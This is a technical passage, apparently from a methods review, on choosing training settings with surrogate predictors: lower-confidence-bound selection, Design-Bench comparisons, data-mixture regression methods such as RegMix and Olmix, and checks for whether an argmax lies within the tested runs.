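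The earlier example had ten settings inside the support and ten outside. The outside settings were 0.5 worse, and their prediction errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1. The plain argmax chose an outside setting about 63% of the time. By the same calculation, the lower-bound rule chooses one 16% of the time with κ = 1 and 2% of the time with κ = 2.

### When the uncertainty is itself wrong

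Suppose the developer's σ is too small at some settings, so that the error can exceed κσ(x) by an amount δ(x). The same steps then give

f(x_L) ≥ f(x*) − 2κσ(x*) − δ(x*) − δ(x_L).

The chosen point again has an unrecorded error, and the search now tends to select settings where σ is too small. In the example with twenty settings, a developer who believes that all errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 subtracts the same amount from every prediction, so the choice again falls outside 63% of the time, whatever the value of κ. If the developer puts the standard deviation of the outside errors at 0.25, half its true value, κ = 2 reduces this only to 25%.

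A predictor's uncertainty estimate does not necessarily grow with distance from its training data. On a toy regression problem, Ziomek and colleagues show that a network that outputs both a prediction and a variance is overconfident outside its training range. A Gaussian process's uncertainty does grow with distance, but the rate depends on the length scale, which the runs hardly determine. With the three runs above, σ at a weight of 0.8 is 21% of its prior value if the length scale is 0.4, and 72% if it is 0.2.

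Ziomek and colleagues propose moving distant predictions towards the average on the training data. Their remedy also moves the variance towards the variance of the training predictions. In the three-run example, this would give a prediction of about 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.066, and a lower bound of about 0.45 for κ = 2. The developer can't treat 0.45 as the worst possible result, because the cubic curve that fitted the same runs perfectly falls to −0.30 at a weight of 1. The rule would still choose a setting near the best run, because it only has to rank the unfamiliar settings below that one.

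### Design-Bench

The researchers who developed COMs also built Design-Bench, a set of eight tasks for comparing offline methods. For each task, a method receives between about 1,100 and 50,000 scored designs and proposes 128 new ones. The benchmark scores the new designs with the true function or a stand-in, and the method's result is the highest score, averaged over eight runs. A score of 1 equals the best design in the full dataset from which the supplied designs come. In every task except Hopper, all the supplied designs score below 1.

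| Task | Variables | Best design supplied | Gradient ascent | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 (DNA sequence) | 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 (DNA sequence) | 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| ChEMBL (drug molecule) | 31 | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| NAS (neural-network design) | 64 | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconductor (material) | 86 | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Ant (robot body) | 60 | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
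| D'Kitty (robot body) | 56 | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 5,126 | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

Gradient ascent here means taking 200 steps uphill on an ordinary predictor, starting from the best designs in the dataset. Its final designs scored far below the best starting designs on Ant and ChEMBL, and slightly below them on NAS and D'Kitty. COMs improved on the designs in the dataset in every task.

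Trabucco and colleagues nevertheless conclude in the Design-Bench paper that gradient ascent is competitive with much more elaborate methods on four of the eight tasks, although earlier work had reported worse results for it. They attribute its good performance partly to rescaling the inputs and scores before training, and note that it remains sensitive to this rescaling and to the number of steps. An engineer would have to get both choices right without access to the true function.

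### The September 2026 comparison

Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five of the tasks under the same protocol. They took most of the older methods' scores from an earlier paper.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| Same, mean of several networks | 0.306 | 0.875 | 0.508 | 0.985 | 0.633 | 11.8 |
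| Same, lowest of several networks | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 | 0.979 | 0.632 | 11.6 |
| CMA-ES | 1.712 | 0.725 | 0.463 | 0.944 | 0.641 | 12.2 |
| CbAS | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.421 | 0.921 | 0.630 | 16.7 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| LTR | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

By average rank, COMs are less than two places ahead of plain gradient ascent, and CbAS is nearly five places behind it. But by score, COMs beat gradient ascent by 0.64 on Ant and 0.10 on D'Kitty, and trail it by at most 0.05 on the other three tasks. CbAS is also far ahead on Ant and slightly behind on those three. Both methods usually score slightly worse than gradient ascent and occasionally score much better. Average rank doesn't reflect this, because a method can drop as many places for a small shortfall in score as for a large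 one.

Comparing the two rows for several networks gives a rough test of the lower-bound idea. Taking the lowest prediction scored within 0.025 of taking the mean on every task, and neither prevented the failure on Ant. Taking the lowest should help if the networks disagree wherever they are wrong, but they probably made similar mistakes on the bad designs, so their disagreement was a poor estimate of the error.

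UGTL, which came first, is Qian and colleagues' own method. It builds sequences of designs from the dataset, starting with poor ones and moving between neighbours, preferably in directions where the average prediction of ten networks increases. The more the networks disagree, the weaker this preference is. A generative model learns from the sequences that improved most, then produces continuations aimed at a score 30% to 50% above the best in the dataset. UGTL groups the most promising results into 128 clusters and submits one design from each. Its lead isn't always meaningful. On TF Bind 10 it scored 0.674 (standard deviation between runs 0.044), while REINFORCE, an incautious search method, scored 0.673 (0.074).

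The idea behind UGTL is the researchers' condition that a predictor be accurate wherever the search goes, which they call algorithm-dependent learnability. Stated exactly, a predictor μ fitted to samples has to satisfy, with high probability,

(1 − β)f(x) ≤ μ(x) ≤ (1 + β)f(x)

at every x that a given search algorithm visits when it runs on μ. For a search that follows gradients, the condition instead limits the error in the predictor's gradient at the visited points to some value ζ. The researchers prove that if the true function is convex and T steps of gradient descent are used to minimise it, the loss is at most

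(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD,

where D is the width of the search range and G is the steepest slope of the true function. The same bound applies to climbing a function with a single, dome-shaped peak. The first term shrinks as the search takes more steps. With a range of width 1 and a gradient error of 0.05, the limit on the loss approaches 0.05.

The condition avoids the impossibility theorems by assuming accuracy where the samples in those theorems don't provide it. Qian and colleagues say the condition motivates UGTL but doesn't prove that the method works.

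### Predictors that rank

LTR, in second place, trains its predictor to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their scores. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar method, distribution-aware ranking (DAR), in March 2026. They split the dataset into the best 20% and the rest, and mostly train on pairs with one design from each group. The loss for a pair is

max(0, 0.4 − [h(better) − h(worse)]),

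where h is the predictor's output. It is zero once the better design leads by at least 0.4. About a tenth of the pairs come from within the best group, so that the predictor also learns the order among good designs. DAR had the best average rank, 1.6, among seven methods on the same five tasks, and another ranking method came second with 2.6.

The researchers also used the Branin function, which has two variables and three equally high peaks, and withheld the best 40% of the sampled points. A predictor trained on squared error produced a flattened surface and missed some of the high regions, while DAR recovered all three peaks. DAR's extrapolation is encouraging because a developer might have as few variables, but ranking errors increased with distance from the data for all three predictors tested, including DAR.

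Qian and two other researchers worked on both papers, and the comparison of 25 methods doesn't include DAR. DAR's reported scores are higher than UGTL's on three of the five tasks, so it isn't clear which of the group's methods is better.

When h is trained to rank, its output does not forecast the evaluation reward, because adding a constant to all of h leaves the loss unchanged. A developer would therefore have no prediction to compare with the measured reward after the final run, and no σ in units of reward for computing a lower bound.

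### Small datasets

Even the smallest Design-Bench dataset has about a hundred times as many examples as Moskovitz and colleagues had exploratory runs. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) study small datasets directly in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*. On a test function with four variables, they found the error in a predictor's gradient rose considerably as they reduced the training set from 8,000 points.

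Fadhel and colleagues' method, OptBias, compensates for scarce data by training on synthetic functions. It fits a Gaussian process to the real data, varies the process's length scale and variance slightly, and treats each resulting prediction function as if it were the true one. Starting from the real data points, it follows each function uphill and downhill to produce sequences that run from low values to high ones. A network trains on many of these functions until it can adapt quickly to a new one, then trains briefly on the real data. Fadhel and colleagues report that OptBias finds better designs than existing methods when data are scarce.

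*ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) builds artificial functions in nearly the same way, but uses them to train a model that converts low-scoring designs directly into high-scoring ones. In the September 2026 comparison, ROOT had the highest score of all 25 methods on D'Kitty (0.971), but on Superconductor it scored 0.451, lower than plain gradient ascent.

These methods depend on the real function resembling the artificial ones, as Fadhel and colleagues acknowledge. The artificial functions contain no new measurements. They all pass near the real data points and elsewhere follow the assumptions of the Gaussian process, which produce smooth curves that return to an average. With ten training runs, those assumptions would determine most of what the network learns. If the evaluation reward drops sharply just beyond the last run, few of the artificial functions will do the same, so the network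 won't learn to avoid the drop.

### The case against caution

If a dataset contains no good designs, a method that stays close to it can't find any. Trabucco and colleagues illustrate this in the Design-Bench paper with the function f(x, y) = −x² − y². Their data include good values of x and good values of y, but few points with both. Plain gradient ascent combined the two and found a design much better than any in the dataset. This works because the two variables don't interact, as in the c = 0 case of the earlier example with two proxy rewards, where the best setting was a combination nobody had tried. Moskovitz and colleagues' target was also an untried combination, and a strict enough mask would have excluded it.

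In the example with twenty settings, caution can also mean missing a better setting. Suppose the outside settings are 0.3 better than the inside ones, with errors as before. The plain argmax then picks an outside setting nearly every time. The cautious rule does so only 63% of the time with κ = 2 and 16% with κ = 3, so the cautious developer often misses the 0.3 improvement. No value of κ is best in both versions of the example, and the developer can't tell from data inside the support which version is true.

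CMA-ES draws designs from a normal distribution, keeps those with the highest predicted scores, refits the distribution to them and repeats, with no penalty for unfamiliar designs. On Ant it scored 1.712, far above the best design in the full dataset, though the standard deviation between runs was 0.754. It would rank first among the 25 methods by average score over the five tasks, but on D'Kitty it did worse than the best design it was given.

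The benchmark's rules favour bold methods like this because only the best of the 128 proposed designs counts. If each design has a 3% chance of being excellent, at least one of the 128 will be excellent 98% of the time, but a developer who can do only one final training run has just a 3% chance. UGTL's clustering also helps under these rules because it makes the designs more varied. The average score of the 128 designs, or the score of the one with the highest prediction, would be more relevant to a single training run.

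Two of the eight tasks also lack a true function. Testing a new superconductor or drug requires a laboratory, so Design-Bench scores those designs with a random forest trained on more data than the competing methods receive. For superconductors, the forest's ranking of held-out materials agrees closely with the real one (a correlation of 0.92). But that agreement is weak evidence that the forest is accurate for designs unlike any real material. A random forest can't predict a value below the lowest in its training data, so it may give too high a score to a design that would fail completely in the laboratory. This could partly explain why gradient ascent beats COMs on the superconductor task.

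Less cautious selection rules do well on TF Bind 8 for another reason. The dataset contains about half of all possible sequences, so a search can hardly get far from the data. The two robot-body tasks have simulators that can score any design, and the harm from careless extrapolation is clear in those tasks.

Some published scores also look unreliable. In the 2022 results, model inversion networks and gradient ascent on an averaged ensemble have identical means and standard deviations on three tasks, probably because of a copying error. Model inversion networks score 0.445 on Ant in those results but 0.906 in the September 2026 comparison.

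### What carries over to reward settings

The ranking of methods on Design-Bench is of little use to a developer with ten training runs. The leading methods train large networks on thousands of examples, and the benchmark allows them 128 attempts. COMs use a predictor with two layers of 2,048 units, which ten data points could not constrain. The value of their limit on overestimation also came from tasks unlike the developer's, and the developer has no spare runs to choose a new one.

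The lower-bound guarantee carries over, since its proof doesn't depend on the number of variables or examples. With two or three settings, a Gaussian process is easy to fit, and the developer can plot μ and σ over the whole search range. σ is harder to get right, because it has to include the variation between random seeds and a few runs can't determine the length scale. It therefore makes sense to compute the lower bound for several plausible length scales. If the chosen setting hardly moves, it depends little on the length scale, but if it moves a lot, a short length scale is safer because it makes σ grow quickly away from the runs.

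The comparison with the best supplied design also carries over. It needs no new measurements, because the developer has already measured the evaluation reward at the best tested setting, apart from noise and some selection bias. A new setting should be chosen only if its lower bound beats that reward. Otherwise, the developer can train at the tested setting. On Ant, where the search ended at about half the score of the best supplied design, this rule would have been much better than trusting the predictor. Starting the search at the best run and limiting how far it moves, as COMs do, is a cruder way to get some of the same protection without estimating σ.

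How cautious to be depends on how much of the compute budget a final run uses. If it uses most of the budget, the developer has one attempt, and a slightly worse but well-supported setting is usually the better choice. With smaller models, the developer may have enough compute for two final runs. They can then train one policy at the lower-bound choice and another at the plain argmax, and keep the one with the higher measured evaluation reward.

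## Observed practice: choosing training-data mixtures by regression

Developers pre-train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus before any reinforcement learning. The corpus combines domains such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and developers have to decide how much of each to use. Several groups do this by training many small models on different mixtures, fitting a predictor to the results, finding the mixture with the best predicted result and training a large model on it.

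Choosing a data mixture is easier than choosing reward settings in two respects. A developer can set any mixture exactly, so every target is attainable. There is also less reason to expect quality to collapse just beyond the tested range, because no policy is optimising against a proxy reward. But the prediction could also fail to carry over from small models to a much larger one.

### RegMix

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models with 1 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens from a different mixture of 17 domains in the Pile, a public collection of text. Together these runs took about 2% of the compute for one model with 1 billion parameters. They drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions that add up to 1. They centred it on each domain's share of the available text and varied its concentration, so some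 mixtures were close to those shares and others consisted almost entirely of one domain.

They chose to predict the loss on held-out text from Pile-CC, the Pile's web pages, because a low loss there correlated with good scores on most benchmarks. Their main predictor was LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees. They tested it by comparing its predicted ranking of mixtures not used to fit it with the measured ranking. The rank correlation was 0.98 for models of the same size as those used for fitting, and 0.97 for 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens. A linear predictor reached 0.88 on the larger models.

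They chose a mixture of 87% Pile-CC and 6% chat logs from a technical support channel, with small amounts of other domains. Some of the 512 runs probably had as much Pile-CC. The Pile's recipe gives it a 14% share, and if the sampling distribution was centred there, about one mixture in eight would exceed 87% at the lowest concentration the researchers used, and about 3% would at ten times that concentration. But the other 13% can be divided among 16 domains in countless ways, so few runs can have come close to the chosen mixture. The predictor was therefore interpolating along the most important variable, the Pile-CC share, but its predictions about how to divide the remainder depended on its assumptions.

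The large model trained on this mixture had a lower Pile-CC loss than any of the 64 others. On the 13 benchmarks that both comparisons include, it averaged 49.0, while the best of the 64 averaged 47.9. Training on Pile-CC alone, which requires no predictor, did nearly as well as the chosen mixture. Across 14 benchmarks, it averaged 46.8, compared with 47.3 for the chosen mixture and 45.1 for the proportions set by the Pile's creators. Most of the improvement on those proportions thus came from using mainly web pages.

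Liu and colleagues compared predictions with measurements at the larger scale only by rank, not by the size of the gain, because small and large models have losses in different ranges. Their results show that the predictor chose a good mixture, but not that it would have forecast the gain accurately.

### Averaging the top candidates

RegMix scores a large number of random candidate mixtures (a million take less than 10 seconds of processor time). Liu and colleagues then train on the average of the 100 with the lowest predicted loss, rather than on the single best, to make the choice more robust.

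Averaging makes the choice more stable. A tree ensemble predicts a single value within each of many small regions, so tiny differences between runs can decide which candidate ranks first. In the earlier example with runs at weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a decision tree's argmax could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. The average of many candidates spread evenly over that range is always close to 0.75.

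A stable choice can still be far from the data. The weight of 0.75 is farther from the best run than 0.5 would have been, and if the predictor overestimates the whole range, it overestimates every candidate in the average. Averaging two good settings can also produce one that is worse than either. In the earlier example with two interfering proxies, the evaluation reward peaked at 0.60 at both (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Candidates divided equally between those peaks would average about (0.25, 0.25), where the reward is 0.575.

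RegMix stays near its data mainly because it draws candidates from the same kind of distribution as the runs, so the search rarely includes kinds of mixture that the runs didn't cover. A developer who averaged the best 100 points of a uniform grid would lose this protection.

### Olmix

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe a method they developed while preparing the pre-training data for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They tested the design choices one at a time, so their study helps show which parts of the procedure matter. In most experiments they mixed 24 topics from a web corpus. Their small models had 30 million parameters, and they trained models with 1 billion parameters on the proposed mixtures, using 100 billion tokens each. They measured quality in bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks, where a lower value means the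 model predicts those answers better.

Their predictor is log-linear. For task i and a mixture with proportions p₁, …, p_m, it predicts a loss of

fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(aᵢ₁p₁ + … + aᵢₘpₘ).

The researchers fit this function separately for each task and average the predictions. Each function has m + 1 coefficients for m domains, so fitting it takes at least m + 1 runs. They tried one to five times this minimum with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. The proposed mixtures improved little beyond about three times the minimum, whatever the number of domains, so they recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs. For 24 domains that is 75 runs, whereas a quadratic with all pairwise interactions would have 300 coefficients to fit. The experiment compared each proposed mixture with the best one found in the same series, so it shows when more runs stop helping this predictor, but not whether the resulting mixture is the best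 possible.

The small number of runs depends on a strong assumption that, along any straight line in the space of mixtures, the predicted loss for one task only rises, only falls or stays constant. The average over tasks can still be best at an interior mixture, because more code may help with programming tasks and harm others. With a single evaluation reward, though, a log-linear predictor has its argmax at the edge of the search range, so it can't represent overoptimisation. A developer choosing reward settings therefore can't adopt the 3(m + 1) rule along with this predictor.

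### Comparing predictors by fit and by result

Chen and colleagues compared the log-linear predictor with LightGBM, a Gaussian process, two predictors built from power laws (BiMix and AutoScale), and the simple rule of using the best mixture among the runs. They first measured how well each predictor's estimates correlated with the losses on held-out mixtures. BiMix did best with 25 runs, and the log-linear predictor did best with 75 or more. LightGBM still did not fit well with 118 runs, the largest number in this test.

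They then fitted every predictor to 128 runs and trained 1-billion-parameter models on the mixtures the predictors proposed. The log-linear predictor's mixture gave the lowest loss, and it also beat the best mixture from those 128 runs.

Held-out fit did not always predict this result reliably. The researchers also tried fitting a separate function to each of three task families and a single function to the overall average. The separate functions fit better (a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.87), but the mixture chosen using them did slightly worse at 1 billion parameters (0.777 bits per byte, compared with 0.774). The measured fit also varied with the choice of test mixtures. The recommended configuration had a correlation of 0.75 in one experiment and 0.98 in another, although the researchers may have calculated the two slightly differently. They also caution that RegMix used the same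 mixtures to decide when to stop fitting LightGBM and to report its accuracy, which would make the reported accuracy somewhat too high.

A different experiment comes closer to testing extrapolation. The researchers drew runs from distributions with three different centres: the natural mixture, which weights each topic by its amount of text; a mixture that an earlier fit had predicted to be good; and one predicted to be bad. They tested each predictor on mixtures in the region where performance was high.

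| Centre of the runs | Correlation in the high-performing region | Loss of the 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture | 0.75 | 0.765 |
| Mixture predicted to be good | 0.84 | 0.763 |
| Mixture predicted to be bad | 0.66 | 0.797 |

When the runs were centred in the wrong place, the predictor was less accurate where it mattered, and the mixture chosen with it was 0.032 worse than the one chosen using natural-centred runs. This gap is about ten times the difference between fitting families and fitting the overall average. All three versions used the same predictor and the same procedure for choosing the mixture, so the location of the runs probably caused the gap.

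### Limits on repetition

A corpus contains only so much text of each kind. If 5% of the available text is code and a developer who needs as many tokens as the corpus contains asks for 40% code, the model sees the same code eight times. Too much repetition reduces quality, but small runs use so little text that they never repeat any. The predictor therefore can't learn about this cost from its data. Chen and colleagues deal with it by limiting each domain's proportion to

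pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ/R,

where Nⱼ is the number of available tokens in domain j, R is the number needed for the full training run and k is the number of times the text may repeat. The web corpus has about 223 billion tokens on software development. With k = 4 and a planned run of 6 trillion tokens, the proportion of this topic can be at most 15%.

The limit can apply to the runs, to the final choice or to both. Limiting only the final choice gave a loss of 0.765. Limiting only the runs gave 0.775, and the chosen mixture required repeating one topic's data five times, so it lay outside the region the runs had covered. Limiting both gave 0.786, although the chosen mixture stayed inside the allowed region.

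In this comparison, allowing choices outside the tested region did less harm than forbidding them. The best result came from testing a wider region than the one the final mixture could be chosen from. A developer choosing reward settings could likewise make some exploratory runs at settings too extreme for the final policy, so that the acceptable settings are well inside the tested region. However, the differences are small, and each rests on one proposed mixture per approach. The test runs were also too short to repeat much text, so the scores don't include the harm from repetition that the limit is meant to prevent.

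### A penalty for unusual mixtures

The average of log-linear functions is convex, so standard software can find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss exactly. Chen and colleagues found that it was better not to use that mixture. Their method instead minimises

predicted loss + λ × KL(p‖p₀),

where p₀ is the natural mixture and λ is 0.05. This KL divergence compares two sets of proportions, not two policies. Software development makes up about 4.5% of the web corpus. Raising it to 15%, with all other topics reduced in proportion, gives a divergence of 0.082 and a penalty of 0.004 bits per byte. The change is worth making only if the predicted loss falls by more than that.

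Without the penalty, the exact solution had the lowest predicted loss by construction. But when the researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models, the mixture chosen with λ = 0.05 had a lower measured loss than the exact solution. The same happened when they mixed seven sources of text instead of 24 topics. They attribute this to errors in the fitted predictor and in the transfer from small models to large ones. Selection bias would also tend to produce this result.

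The penalty measures a mixture's distance from the natural mixture p₀, not how well the runs cover it. Two mixtures equally far from p₀ get the same penalty, even if one is next to several runs and the other is next to none. The penalty guards against extrapolation in the standard set-up only because the researchers also centre the runs on p₀. In the experiment that moved the centre, they kept p₀ where it was, so the penalty pulled the choice away from the middle of the runs. A developer choosing reward settings has no natural mixture. The closest equivalent would be a setting that has already worked well, with exploratory runs around it.

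The penalty also does not help every predictor. It raised the measured loss from 0.777 to 0.790 with BiMix and from 0.798 to 0.805 with AutoScale. BiMix may already avoid extreme mixtures well enough, because it predicts a very large loss whenever a domain's share approaches zero. Scoring random candidates gave a lower loss than an exact search for BiMix (0.768) but a higher one for AutoScale (0.809). A developer would need to train models on several proposed mixtures to find out which kind of search suits their predictor.

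The final mixtures were fairly close to the natural mixture. In a larger experiment with 64 domains, one of the best mixtures differed from the natural one by a total variation distance of 0.127, so about 13% of the tokens would have to move between domains to turn one into the other. The chosen mixture was therefore probably within the general region the runs covered, though with so many domains, no run would have used nearly the same proportions.

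Chen and colleagues compared the order of results predicted for 30-million-parameter models with the order measured on larger models, so the comparison can't separate errors in the predictor from errors in transferring its predictions to larger models. Training one small model on each proposed mixture would separate them, and would add only a few runs to the 128 similar ones they had already done.

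### Reusing an old optimum

Developers add and revise datasets throughout a project, and each change could require a new set of runs. Chen and colleagues tested a method that needs fewer runs. They kept the old proportions among the unchanged domains, treated those domains as a single unit, and fitted only the shares of that unit and of each new domain. Over five changes, this took 216 small runs and improved on the natural mixture by 11.6%. Starting afresh each time took 832 runs and improved on it by 12.2%. Starting afresh with only the minimum number of runs, 267 in total, improved on it by 10.8%, so reusing the old proportions worked better than fitting everything with too little data.

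The approach works less well when old and new domains affect the same tasks. After the researchers added a large dataset of code, the best share for the web corpus's software topic changed considerably. In a second version, they refitted that topic's share and each source's total share, but kept the other proportions within the web corpus and within the code dataset. This version recovered most of the remaining difference, using 272 runs in total. A developer who adds a proxy reward can likewise save runs by keeping the old ratios among the existing rewards, but this is risky for any reward that interacts with the new one.

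### Choosing new runs where the predictor is uncertain

RegMix and Olmix train all their small models before fitting the predictor. Wen, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *MixAtlas*, instead use the predictor to decide which small model to train next. They chose data for models that process images and text, and fitted two separate mixtures: one of five kinds of task and one of ten kinds of image. Their predictor is a Gaussian process. After some initial runs, it selects the candidate mixture with the highest value of

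μ(p) + κσ(p),

where μ is the predicted score and σ its uncertainty. The researchers train a small model on that mixture, refit the predictor and repeat. Adding the uncertainty is the reverse of a lower confidence bound. Optimism is affordable here because a bad guess costs only one small run, whose result then corrects the predictor.

The method returns the mixture with the highest measured score among the small models, not the one that maximises the predictor, so the researchers have already tried the final mixture on a small model. Some selection bias remains, and the result still has to transfer to a larger model.

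To choose the mixture of tasks, Wen and colleagues allowed 50 runs with 500-million-parameter models, and then trained 7-billion-parameter models. With Qwen2, their mixture averaged 50.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for their version of RegMix and 46.7 for equal shares of each task. With the newer Qwen2.5, the scores were 54.3, 52.5 and 49.8, in the same order. The gain over RegMix can't all be credited to the use of uncertainty, because the two methods also used different predictors and made the final choice differently. Their version of RegMix used LightGBM, fitted to 50 runs. In the Olmix experiments, LightGBM still fitted poorly with 118 runs, though those experiments had more domains.

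The results for the image mixture warrant more caution. The MixAtlas mixture has almost identical scores with both language models on eight of the ten benchmarks. On one of these, it scores 36.48 with both models, while RegMix's score rises from 23.35 to 44.27. Such close agreement between two different 7-billion-parameter models is unlikely and may be due to a reporting error. In both sets of results, MixAtlas compares the final scores with those of other methods, not with the Gaussian process's predictions.

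### Changing the mixture during training

*REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extends RegMix by choosing a new mixture at five points during the large model's training. The researchers record each small model's loss at intervals and fit a predictor that estimates the loss at the next interval from the training step, the mixture and the current loss. They use the same fitted predictor for every choice, without training more small models, and average the top candidates as RegMix does.

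In the offline version, they plan the whole schedule before training starts. Each predicted loss becomes an input to the next prediction, so errors can accumulate. In the online version, they use the large model's measured loss at each point instead. They multiply this loss by a correction factor of about 1.41 before giving it to the predictor, because large models have lower losses than small ones.

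Both versions apply the predictor to situations missing from its data. Each small model trained on one mixture throughout, so its loss at every step came from that mixture. After the first switch, the large model starts training on a new mixture from a loss it reached with a different one. Even if the step, the loss and the new mixture are each within the tested range, no small run had that combination. Measuring the loss stops earlier prediction errors from accumulating, but it doesn't provide data on what happens after a switch.

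The schedules nevertheless worked slightly better than a fixed mixture. With 512 small models, the offline schedule averaged 48.1 on 13 benchmarks and the online schedule averaged 48.4, compared with 47.4 for RegMix. With 128 small models, they averaged 47.9 and 48.2. All 26 configurations that Zhao and colleagues tested beat RegMix's score, though many shared the same small runs. The online version produces a predicted and a measured loss at every switch, but the researchers use the measured losses to choose mixtures and report the benchmark scores as their results.

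### From small models to large ones

All four methods assume that a mixture good for a small model is also good for a large one. Chen and colleagues tested this by training small and large models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation with 1-billion-parameter models was 0.90 for models with 30 million parameters, but only 0.73 for models with 1 million. RegMix reported success with 1-million-parameter models, but according to Chen and colleagues, the models in its public code have closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also did well in their test.

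Suppose the scores of small and large models follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If a developer tests many mixtures on small models and picks the best, their expected improvement over an average mixture is a fraction ρ of what they would get by testing the same mixtures on large models. They lose about a tenth of the possible gain when the correlation is 0.90, and about a quarter when it is 0.73. This calculation applies only to tested mixtures, not to a predictor's argmax outside the support, where the developer has neither tested small models nor measured the correlation.

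There is less evidence for larger models. Liu and colleagues calculated that repeating their test of 64 mixtures with 3-billion-parameter models would take 3.2 trillion training tokens, more than they could run. Their mixture beat the proportions set by the Pile's creators on most tasks when they trained 7-billion-parameter models, but comparing two mixtures can't establish whether the best mixture stays the same as models grow. Chen and colleagues used their method for Olmo 3, but their controlled comparisons only go up to 1 billion parameters.

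Even the ranking of reward settings may not carry over from small policies to larger ones. In the experiments on overoptimisation, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after fewer than half as many steps as a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the same judge. A developer who fits a predictor to small policies therefore needs at least a few runs with larger ones, including settings on both sides of the predicted peak, before relying on the predictor's argmax.

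## Diagnostics before and after training at the chosen point

Before training at the argmax, a developer can use the existing data to check whether earlier runs closely surround it, how far it moves when the scores or the fitted curve change slightly, and how much of its predicted advantage could be noise. For a target on proxy rewards, saved answers from the starting model give some idea of whether any policy can reach it. The developer still needs a training run to find out whether the evaluation reward is high there.

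### Whether runs surround the argmax

Suppose a developer varies two settings across twelve runs. After rescaling, the runs are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and the predictor's argmax is at the centre. Common measures of support give conflicting results for this point.

| Measure | At the centre | At one of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Inside | On the edge |
| Distance to the nearest other run | 1.00 | 0.52 |
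| Kernel density, bumps 0.3 wide (run = 1) | 0.03 | 1 |
| Kernel density, SciPy's default width (run = 1) | 0.61 | 1 |
| Leverage, flat plane | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Leverage, full quadratic | Infinite | 0.42 |

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the runs. If only one setting varies, the hull is the tested range. A point x lies inside the hull if there are nonnegative weights aᵢ that sum to 1 and satisfy Σaᵢxᵢ = x, which standard software can check almost instantly. The test detects an argmax beyond the outermost runs, but the hull also includes every gap between them. The centre passes with a weight of 1/12 on each run, although nobody has trained a policy anywhere near it.

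Distance does reveal the gap, since the centre is about twice as far from any run as neighbouring runs are from each other. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari, 2025) used this kind of check to keep a search near its data. It rejected any candidate whose average distance to the 20 nearest training points exceeded a limit that 95% of a separate set of examples had met. A developer with ten runs would use the nearest one or two, and should count runs rather than measurements. Moskovitz and colleagues took 20 measurements from each run, so the 20 nearest points could all have come from one run. Distance also depends on how the developer scales the settings, and a short distance doesn't make a prediction reliable if the evaluation reward changes quickly.

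Kernel density estimation, which Moskovitz and colleagues used for their mask, depends heavily on the kernel width. With narrow kernels, the estimated density at the empty centre of the ring is 3% of the density at a run. With SciPy's default width it is 61%, so a cut-off at half the density of the runs would leave the centre in the search.

Leverage is the factor φ(x)ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹φ(x) that multiplies the noise variance in the earlier regression formula, so it depends on the type of curve being fitted. For a flat plane, leverage is lowest at the centre, because the errors of the twelve runs average out there. For a full quadratic, leverage at the centre is infinite, because every run satisfies x² + y² = 1, and adding c(1 − x² − y²) to the predictor therefore raises the centre by c without changing anything at the runs. Adding one run at the centre would reduce the leverage there to 1. Low leverage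 is reassuring only if the fitted class is flexible enough to contain the true curve.

None of these measures uses the evaluation rewards. They can show that an argmax lacks support, but not whether the reward drops there.

### How far the argmax moves

To see how much the argmax depends on any single run, the developer can leave out one run at a time, refit the predictor and mark each new argmax on a plot of the settings. If the marks form a tight cluster, no single run determined the choice. If leaving out one run moves the argmax to the edge of the search range, the developer should repeat that run before trusting the result.

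When testing the predictor, the developer has to leave out whole runs. Suppose chance shifts the evaluation reward of an entire run by about 0.03, while each measurement within a run has an error of only 0.005. If the developer splits the measurements at random, a test point from step 1,000 has neighbours from steps 900 and 1,100 of the same run in the fitting data. A flexible predictor can learn the run's shift from those neighbours, so the test error comes out near 0.005. The final policy will come from a new run, and the predictor will have no measurements from which to learn that run's shift, so the prediction error will be nearer 0.03. When resampling, the developer should likewise draw whole runs with all their measurements.

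Leaving out random runs mostly tests how well the predictor interpolates between the remaining ones. A harder and more relevant test is to leave out the runs with the highest evaluation rewards, fit the predictor to the rest, and check whether the settings that maximise its prediction are close to those of the omitted runs.

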